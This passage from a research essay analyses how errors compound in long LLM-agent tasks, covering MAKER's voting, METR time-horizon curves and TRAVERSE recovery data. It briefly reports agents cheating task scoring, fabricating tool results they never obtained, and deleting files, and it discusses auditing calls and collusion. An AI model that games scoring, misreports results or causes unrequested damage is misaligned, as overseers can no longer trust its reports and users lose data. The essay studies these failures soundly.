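Although gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini in Meyerson and colleagues' price list, it would cost more overall because it would need about 100 votes per move. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because the service offering gpt-oss-20B was less reliable. At gpt-4.1-mini's error rate, the first three votes should settle more than 99% of moves.

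### What happens to the geometric decay

MAKER's chance of success still follows (1-e)^n, but e is now the chance that the software accepts a wrong move. For any fixed k, a long enough run will almost certainly fail. But the chance of success holds steady if e falls in inverse proportion to n, and voting can achieve that with a few extra calls per step. LeCun's conclusion therefore doesn't hold for this task, even though every call is autoregressive and can be wrong.

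MAKER isn't a pure language model, since ordinary software counts the votes, and LeCun might point this out in reply. But MAKER only compares repeated answers from the same model, whereas the systems he had in mind use a second network to judge the answers.

A better objection is that a short program solves Towers of Hanoi perfectly, and MAKER's prompt already contains the method. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and present the run as a test of carrying out a plan, not of making one. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and names planning and generating ideas as the next step.

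### Steps that the model keeps getting wrong

The formula uses one value of p for every step, but some steps are much harder than others. One move in the full run took 18 votes to settle. In some replies, the model misread which end of a list was the top of the peg and tried to put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was disk 2. These replies wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes between two answers. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

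If the right answer is less likely than some wrong one, more votes make an error more likely. Suppose the model is perfect on every move but one, and on that move it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The run succeeds 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. The model's average error rate in this example is below one in a million, so a low average doesn't guarantee that voting will work.

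In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a single row have to swap sides. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a three-vote lead to accept a move. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and never with 13, although the 13-checker version takes only 195 moves. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate never exceeded 8% on any move they tested, which helps explain why voting works so well there.

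Many of the errors on the hard steps came from writing one checker too many or too few in a long row of the same colour. MAKER's format check counts disks, and a similar check that counted checkers would reject those replies. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting without such a check, so their result may understate what the full MAKER system could do on this puzzle.

When the votes on a single move disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's own method has the model write out eight moves at a time. It then takes votes on the current move from sequences that start at the current position and the previous one. o4-mini solved the 13-checker puzzle 76% of the time with this method, using nearly five times as many tokens as plain voting. The method still fails if every vote is for the same wrong move, because agreement skips the longer check. Pushkin and Abbé describe the problem as a lack of recovery, but their method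 also works before a move is committed and never revises one afterwards.

Researchers often call this problem correlated errors. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, solutions, programs and answers were correct. The median correlation between errors in repeated samples from the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote of three was hardly better than one vote. Separate samples from one prompt are independent draws, so a correlation this high means the model is reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others. Models from different families shared fewer errors, but the average correlation was still about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model of voting, a vote among an unlimited number of voters, each 99% accurate and with errors correlated at that level,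 would still be wrong 0.13% of the time, or about 1,400 times in a million moves.

Meyerson and colleagues checked for repeated errors before the full run. They ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. But each run had only about 22 errors, so the test couldn't rule out that as many as 13% of errors would recur. The full run is stronger evidence.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports a similar success on business tasks, with five votes cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.11%, but its figures are hard to reconcile. An error rate of 0.11% is almost exactly what five independent votes would give, yet the lowest correlation the paper reports between errors is about 0.08. Under a standard model of correlated votes, even that correlation would leave an error rate of about 0.8%.

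### Tasks without Hanoi's advantages

In Towers of Hanoi, the current position and the last move contain everything the next call needs. Most work is harder to hand over. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the trade-off between the decline in performance as a context grows and the information lost at each handoff to a fresh one. They tested their model on reconciling a ledger, with each agent handling five steps and passing a summary to the next. The model predicted that splitting the task would help beyond about ten steps, and it did help at the three lengths they tested, 20, 50 and 100 steps.

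Splitting a task as finely as possible isn't always best, though. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided the same tax decisions among different numbers of agents, without voting. Accuracy was 72% with one agent, 83% with each of two intermediate divisions and 77% with the finest. With only 40 cases, the difference between the intermediate divisions and the finest could be chance. When Santos inserted one false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and most in the finely divided ones. MAKER's format check would probably miss such a record, and later calls would use it as if it were true.

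Voting also requires software to recognise when two answers are the same. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a system that compared hazard analyses written by different models. At first it required exact matches and reported 100% disagreement, because the models used different names for the same components. Its developers switched to comparing the words in each item, but this still missed many paraphrases.

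Models can instead vote on whether a finished piece of work is correct, rather than voting on each small step. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one model judged complete mathematical proofs and was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. It caught 41.4% of the flawed proofs with 16 votes per proof and 39.7% with 64.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version of MAKER that works out the steps itself. Agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, other agents vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards handling tasks without a known plan. Unlike a business strategy, though, multiplication splits neatly into parts and has one right answer.

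### Checking before an action or repairing it afterwards

MAKER votes on each move before making it, so a wrong vote does no harm if the right answer wins. In the three-state model, voting lowers both q, the rate of new repairable errors, and v, the rate of direct irreversible failures, whereas repairing errors afterwards raises only r. If an agent were about to email a salary letter, several model calls could each choose the attachment, and the software would send nothing until one choice led by enough votes.

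In the earlier example, with one irreversible violation per 10,000 actions, repair could not raise the chance of surviving 10,000 actions above about 37%. Voting would raise it to 99.99% if the votes were independent and the winner needed a lead of two. But if half of the violations came from a misunderstanding that affects every vote, voting couldn't prevent those, and the chance of survival would be about 61%.

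This protection works only if casting a vote has no side effects. If each call can send the email while working out its answer, the damage may be done before the software counts the votes. This problem did not arise in the MAKER run, because its moves were only text and any move in Towers of Hanoi can be reversed. The mathematics also applies to irreversible actions, but the run did not test it on any.

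MAKER must also choose a move at every step, whereas an agent can often decline to act. Li and Hai prove that the worse a wrong approval is compared with a wrong refusal, the more votes a system should require before approving. In their tests, setting the threshold this way reduced the total loss from errors by about 13% compared with a simple majority, and by about 16% when the threshold also accounted for correlated errors.

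Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps bring other safety benefits, because people can audit and restrict each call more easily, and the agents have less opportunity to collude. But a voter who sees only one step can miss a harmful combination of steps. If one call chooses the payroll file as an attachment and another adds an outside recipient, each choice may look reasonable on its own.

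## METR's task data: does the risk of failure fall on longer tasks?

MAKER's results are easy to compare with (1-e)^n because Towers of Hanoi has a known number of moves. For tasks like debugging a program, which have no fixed number of steps, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures length by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Its results are the best-known evidence on how agents' success declines as ordinary computer work gets longer.

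### How METR measures time horizons

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compiled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, which takes a person eight hours.

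METR hires people with relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and normally takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the model passes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and a fifth of tasks four times as long. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

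The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

The horizon is also based only on each run's final result. An agent that breaks its program and repairs it before the end still passes, so the 50% horizon already includes the agent's own recoveries, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out.

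### Ord's half-life

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-t/h}$$

If the risk of failure is constant for each minute a task would take a human, an agent that passes 50% of one-hour tasks should pass 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. This is LeCun's curve with human minutes in place of tokens. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the error rate e is about 1.15% per minute.

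The curve has only one adjustable number, so it can be tested against METR's results. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Kwa and colleagues' study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

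Ord took this fit as a hint about why agents fail. If a task is a chain of subtasks and failing any of them ruins the whole task, one would expect a constant hazard. Ord added that this would suggest agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

That last inference doesn't follow, because an agent can repair most of its errors and still have a constant hazard. In the three-state model, the agent that repaired five out of six errors had a constant long-run hazard of about 0.5% per action. An agent that makes an error in 0.5% of its actions and repairs none of them has the same hazard, so METR's pass rates would look alike for both.

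The tasks may also not be chains of the kind Ord described. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Much of that work is fixing faults, though the agent need not have caused them.

### Hamilton's reanalysis

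In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis in which the hazard can rise or fall. If h is again the 50% horizon, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

When k, called the shape, equals 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is Ord's. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6 and at most about 0.9 for the leading ones. For people attempting the same tasks, it was about 0.37.

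This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard model. A better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with two adjustable parameters always fits at least as well as a special case of it with one. But in February, Ord explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model.

The table gives the success rates that follow from each shape.

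| Task length compared with the 50% horizon | Constant hazard (shape 1) | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For an agent with a one-hour horizon and a shape of 0.6, the hazard is about 3.6% per human minute at one minute, 0.7% at an hour and 0.4% at four hours. The agent succeeds more often than Ord's original curve predicts on tasks longer than its horizon, and less often on shorter ones. A low shape is therefore better for someone who wants an occasional success on a very long task, but worse for someone who needs nearly every short task to succeed.

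The gap between agents and people looks large. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's 2025 post gives 6.25% as the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under a constant hazard, the success rate is squared with each doubling, which gives 0.4%. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.37 gives 22%.

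METR's curve records only whether each run passed, not when during the run anything went wrong. A four-hour task is also a different task from a one-hour task, not the same task continued for three more hours, so a hazard that falls as tasks get longer need not fall during a run. The curve therefore doesn't show that people recover from their mistakes better than agents do, or that agents recover to some extent too.

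### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent never recovers from anything, and within any one task its hazard is constant. Over all tasks together, the success rate is

$$0.5\times 2^{-4t}+0.5\times 2^{-t/4}$$

where t is in hours. This agent has a 50% horizon of about 45 minutes. A constant hazard with the same horizon would give 6% at three hours, but the formula gives about 30%. By then the agent fails practically all the hard tasks, and making the tasks longer reduces its success only on the easy ones. The hazard for the whole pool has fallen although no task became safer as the agent worked on it.

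Ord raised this possibility in 2025, before Hamilton's analysis, and added that it could also explain the human curve, which pools people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the pooled hazard would fall if some people's hazards were much lower than others'. So the human shape parameter of 0.37 may partly reflect differences in ability among the people who attempted the tasks.

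Zhao shows that the pooled curve can't determine how the hazard changes within individual tasks. A mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, or any of METR's logistic curves with β of 1 or less. Tasks with rising hazards can also produce the same curves. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they give the same success rate at every task length.

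METR's repeated runs show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every one of those tasks, six independent runs of a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian, cited by Zhao, found that across METR's data as a whole, the runs in 83% of the sets of repeated runs all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% expected from independent runs.

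Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. If 20-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an agent than three-minute ones, its success rate barely drops between them, and a survival analysis will show a very low hazard in that range. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

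Errors in the human times can also make the hazard appear to fall. If the recorded times are wrong, some tasks that appear long are really short, and vice versa, which flattens the success curve. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human times lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks where METR relied on an expert's guess, the factor was four.

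The same note reports an attempt to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to seven hours and 38 minutes and slightly raised the 80% horizon. The ratio between them fell from about 10 to 6, which on a Weibull curve corresponds to a rise in the shape parameter from roughly 0.5 to 0.6. METR regards the size of the correction as very uncertain. If it is about right, noise explains part of the low shape, but the corrected value is still well below 1.

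### What repeated runs can add

Zhao also got some information about single tasks by looking at how often two runs of the same task both succeed. If every task has a constant hazard and a two-hour task is as hard per minute as a one-hour task, the chance of passing the one-hour task twice should equal the chance of passing the two-hour task once, because the total risk is the same.

If the hazard falls within a task, the second hour of a two-hour run is safer than the first. The single run then has to be longer than two hours to be as risky as two one-hour runs. If the hazard rises within a task, a run shorter than two hours is enough. When every task has a Weibull hazard with shape k, multiplied by some level of difficulty of its own, the matching run is longer by a factor of

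$$2^{1/k}$$

For a shape of 0.6, this factor is about 3.2. Differences in difficulty don't invalidate the comparison as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

Where this method gives a clear result, it shows a rising hazard. In METR's current data, the typical factor across 20 models was only about 1.6, which corresponds to a shape of about 1.5. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 2, which would have shown a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs that METR had launched at different times, the interval lay entirely below 2 for all five leading models in METR's original data.

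That is weak evidence for a rising hazard, though. In the newer data, only three of the five leading models that allowed the same comparison had intervals below 2. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten leading models had an interval below 2. Runs may also share causes of failure unrelated to the task, such as a faulty server, and Zhao's check for this had little statistical power.

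Even a solid result could have two explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work, as Sinha and colleagues saw when models had their own earlier mistakes in context. Or long tasks may be harder for agents than the time humans take on them suggests. To tell these apart, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running sum. Still, this is the only attempt to measure the hazard within tasks from METR's data, and it found no sign of the decline that self-correction was supposed to explain.

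### The disagreement over very reliable work

The Weibull curve is not clearly better than METR's own. In its March note, METR left out each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted several kinds of curve to the rest, and checked how well each curve predicted the results left out. The Weibull and most of the logistic curves did about equally well. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model, which suggests there isn't enough data to estimate a separate steepness for each model.

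The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve nearly agree in the middle, where METR has the most information, but disagree at the ends. According to Ord, the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as on the log-logistic curve. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, but concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

The factor of 20 depends on how each curve fits the easiest tasks, and isn't fixed by the two formulas. When a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve have the same 50% and 80% horizons, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of only about two.

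Those tasks have a surprising amount of influence on the fitted curve. The log-logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost always succeed on a very short task, so a single odd failure there counts heavily against the fit and makes the whole curve shallower. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had only improved, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

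METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could dominate the result. But reliability this high is what matters to anyone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it.

### Longer horizons in 2026

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged set of 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, although METR timed people on only five of these 31 and estimated the rest. The update raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

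By May this set had become too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

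The exact horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

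A model with a 27-hour horizon would be very reliable only on much shorter tasks. With a constant hazard, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. With a shape of 0.6, the limit would be about 84 seconds.

LeCun's argument still fits this record poorly if it is taken as a forecast. The failure rate per human minute has fallen fast while tasks got longer, rather than staying fixed, which matches Sinha and colleagues' reading of the formula.

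Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons up to early 2025 mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and tool use. But we can't tell from the horizons alone whether models got better at recovering from mistakes. In Hamilton's fits, as Ord describes them, the shape hardly changed as models improved, and almost all of the progress came from a lower hazard at every length.

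Either better recovery or fewer mistakes would produce that pattern. In the three-state example, halving the agent's error rate would roughly halve its long-run hazard, and so would raising its recovery rate from 25% to 55%.

Progress has also been slower on work without a clear right answer, which the 27-hour figure doesn't cover. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent doing this kind of work can't find its mistakes by running a test, so it has to rely more on intrinsic self-correction.

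### Failed tasks and permanent harm

METR's time horizons don't distinguish recoverable mistakes from permanent ones. One of its tasks, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. An agent that writes a faulty script and stops has failed, even though it could have fixed the script in a few more minutes. An agent that deletes the only copy of the example files, and so can no longer work out the conversion rules, gets the same failing score. A third agent might delete an unrelated file but still deliver a correct script, and it would pass unless the scoring software checks for the missing file.

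Besides scoring the result, METR searches the records of runs for signs that an agent cheated the scoring, and people review the suspicious ones. This checks what the agent did during the run, but only for one kind of misconduct, and it doesn't yield a rate of irreversible violations.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. This is the closest they came to testing less forgiving conditions. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Permanent errors may account for some of that drop, because mistakes should be harder to undo when resources run out or the environment changes. But a messy task can also just be harder to understand, and an overall rating doesn't separate the two causes. Agents' success on the messier tasks still improved over time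 at about the same pace as on the cleaner ones.

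## TRAVERSE: how often agents recover from a first mistake

METR's pass rates can't distinguish an agent that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes many and fixes them, because that requires a record of which steps went wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, published in September 2026, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked the first mistake, if there was one. They released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

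In 565 of the runs, agents fixed reported problems in software projects. In 1,851, which the paper calls computer use, they did a wide range of tasks by typing commands in a Linux terminal rather than clicking on a screen. In the other 102, they analysed biological data. A step consists of the agent's reasoning, one action and the environment's response. The runs average 28 steps in software, 33 in computer use and 10 in science. The software and computer-use agents used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

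### What counts as a mistake

A step counts as a mistake if the agent made a decision that changed something (not just read a file), the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led the task away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first such step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

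TRAVERSE counts a run as recovered if the agent makes a mistake and still solves the task. This gives one result per run, based on the final outcome, so it differs from the per-step recovery rate in the three-state model. A run counts as recovered even if the mistake was harmless, and as unrecovered if the agent repaired its first mistake but failed because of another. The measure also ignores permanent damage, which agents caused in a few of the solved runs.

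For software and computer use, Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised step labels from existing datasets. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these datasets. In failed runs, its annotators worked backwards from the failed test to the earliest decision that caused it. In solved runs, they marked steps that were redundant or that the agent later reversed. If some of those reversed steps were labelled as mistakes in TRAVERSE, part of what looks like recovery is ordinary trial and error.

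### After the first mistake

Human annotators marked a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and agents still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning. Agents that did notice usually did so after an error message. When nothing was visibly wrong, they caught the mistake in about one run in seven. The figures on noticing come from language models that read the runs, not from the human annotators.

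The 30.5% recovery rate depends on the mix of tasks. Among runs with a marked mistake, agents solved the task 72% of the time in software and 19% of the time in computer use in a terminal. About three quarters of these runs were terminal runs, which lowers the average. An equal mix would have given about 45%.

The 72% and 19% cover only runs with a marked mistake, so they are not overall success rates. The paper's counts also allow a comparison with runs that had no marked mistake.

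| Share of runs that solved the task | With a marked mistake | Without one | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 72% | about 76% | about 74% |
| Computer use | 19% | about 50% | about 36% |

Software runs with a marked mistake succeeded almost as often as those without one. In computer use, runs with a marked mistake succeeded much less often. But half of the terminal runs without a marked mistake also failed. Across all three kinds of work, 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, had no first mistake that anyone could identify. Rahman and colleagues call these failures diffuse, meaning that they build up from several weak decisions instead of a single mistake.

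In these runs, agents solved 343 tasks despite a marked mistake and failed 588 without one. LeCun's formula allows for neither outcome, because it treats a flawless output and a successful one as the same thing.

### A two-state chain

Most of the software and terminal runs have a label on every step, so we can see how often one mistake follows another. In software, the next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates are 5.3% and 58.1%.

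These rates define a chain with two states, correct and wrong. Let q be the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and s the chance of a wrong step after another wrong one. The long-run share of wrong steps is then

$$\frac{q}{q+(1-s)}$$

The table compares the chain with the labelled steps in Rahman and colleagues' data. The forecast share of error-free runs is (1-q)^n, where n is the average run length, 28 or 33 steps.

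| | Software | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a spell of wrong steps | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps, from the chain | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of steps labelled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Error-free runs, geometric forecast | 43% | 17% |
| Error-free runs, observed | 54% | 55% |

The close match on the share of wrong steps is not evidence for the chain, because over a long record agents enter and leave stretches of wrong steps about equally often, and that alone determines the share.

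The number of error-free runs is a better test, and the forecast of that number is much too low for computer use. One reason is that run lengths vary widely, and short runs are much more likely to be flawless than a run of average length. Mistakes also cluster. The 6,257 wrong steps in terminal runs form roughly 2,600 separate spells in only 829 runs, or about three spells for each run with a mistake. So about two thirds of the spells began after the agent had already made a mistake and returned to correct steps. Either self-conditioning or a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern.

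The selection of runs also affects the comparison. Li and colleagues discarded runs that timed out and 1,958 correct runs of fewer than ten steps, many of which were probably flawless. The observed 54% and 55% therefore don't estimate how often agents in general complete a run without a mistake.

In the chain, the step after a wrong one is correct 60% of the time in software and 42% of the time in computer use, so a streak of wrong steps typically ends within two or three steps. Yet 81% of the terminal runs with a mistake still failed. The chain's rates don't measure recovery, because a step is labeled correct if it is reasonable given what the agent knows, and a reasonable step can build on an old error without removing it.

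*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a terminal task in which an agent tried to move into a code repository's folder before building a website. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Each page may have been good, but under the three-state model the run had been contaminated since step 2.

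Failed runs therefore often end with a step labelled correct, as about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs did. Some of these were diffuse failures, which have no step labelled wrong, so their last step was automatically labelled correct.

### Why software agents recover more often

Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between software and computer use to feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, but tests can expose a fault that the agent missed and confirm its repair. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but often had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it.

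In both software and computer use, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed their mistake. In software, 76% of runs recovered in either case, slightly above the overall 72%, probably because the comparison leaves out some runs. In computer use, 18% recovered when the agent noticed and 16% when it didn't. Pooling all the runs makes noticing look harmful, because agents noticed more often in the terminal, where they rarely recovered anyway.

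Feedback is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the terminal tasks were also harder, as the runs without a marked mistake show. Some of the software runs used OpenHands, a program for running agents that doesn't record their reasoning. If the judges included those runs, agents may have noticed more mistakes than the 76% suggests. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between domains "directional".

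A controlled experiment gives better evidence that feedback affects detection. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had six models carry out 24 tasks with simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. In most runs, the software that ran the tools introduced one fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout, while others returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

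Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no added fault, sometimes because the simulated services had returned real errors. Assuming the same background rate in the runs with added faults, agents detected roughly 88% of the explicit errors and 44% of the wrong values. Asking them to check every result did not help. The three reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but were more likely to change what they did next.

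The experiment provides less evidence about recovery. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as the same model's run without a fault, but two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Only removing a tool clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. A wrong value appeared only once and didn't change the underlying data, so an agent could ignore it and still finish correctly.

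Missing a fault can be worse when the agent has to report what it found. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68% of runs with faulty tools, but in 6 to 26% of the runs they confidently reported a result they had never obtained. The agents went wrong when they first saw bad data and accepted it, before any retry. Adding a second language model to check the tools' output and send the agent corrections increased recovery and reduced fabrication.

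### Repairing an error and finishing the task

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made during tasks in desktop programs and on websites. The researchers counted an error as repaired once it no longer hindered the agent, even if the agent didn't finish the task. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them all.

Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in the desktop tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks, typically within two or three steps. That is far more than the 18.7% that Li and Cai found for a small model on tool-use tasks. But the effect on the final result depended on whether the agent repaired everything:

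| Errors repaired in the run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Runs in which agents repaired only some of their errors did no better than runs in which they repaired none. The comparison is a little unfair, since a partly repaired run must contain at least two errors and may involve a harder task. Still, it shows how errors can compound even when agents repair most of them. If an agent has a 54.8% chance of repairing each error, independently of the others, it will repair all of them in only 16% of runs with three errors.

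On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. This counts against the idea that stronger models are worse at correcting themselves because their remaining errors are deeper.

Earlier errors didn't always make later ones harder to fix. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to repair every time.

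Results are much worse when researchers start from runs that failed. In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents resumed their own failed desktop runs at points up to 25 steps after the decisive error. They saw the earlier history but received no warning. Even with three tries, the best agent, GPT 5.5, completed at most 25.5% of the tasks at any starting point. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error in up to 44.0% of cases but never completed more than 7.7% of the tasks.

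Here too, noticing the error helped only slightly. Averaged across six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place, or fixed one of its consequences and missed others. The typical error took 17 steps to become visible. Of the errors that ever became visible, 60% showed no clear evidence until the final step.

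These low rates are compatible with Duan and colleagues' higher ones because Hu and colleagues started only from errors that the agent had failed to undo in a run that then failed. This excluded the mistakes that agents repaired quickly, so the experiment measures how well agents deal with the errors that remain.

Training on recoveries helped more in Hu and colleagues' experiment than in Li and Cai's. Hu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to continue from failed runs, using examples in which a checker had confirmed the repair. This raised the share of errors the model detected from 19.9% to 35.2%, while training on a similar amount of text from successful runs raised it only to 23.6%. But the model trained on recoveries still completed none of the tasks when it resumed the earlier model's failed runs 20 or more steps after the error.

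### When a run can still be saved

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 terminal runs, of which 1,184 failed. In the typical failed run, the agent made the decisive error at step 7 of 27, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

TRAVERSE also marks, in hindsight, the point after which a run never recovered, which typically came just one step after the decisive error. This gap measures how soon agents stopped making useful corrections, which can happen well before repair becomes impossible. In the website example, the point came at step 6, when the agent committed itself to working in the wrong folder, but it might still have saved the run at step 23 by moving the finished pages.

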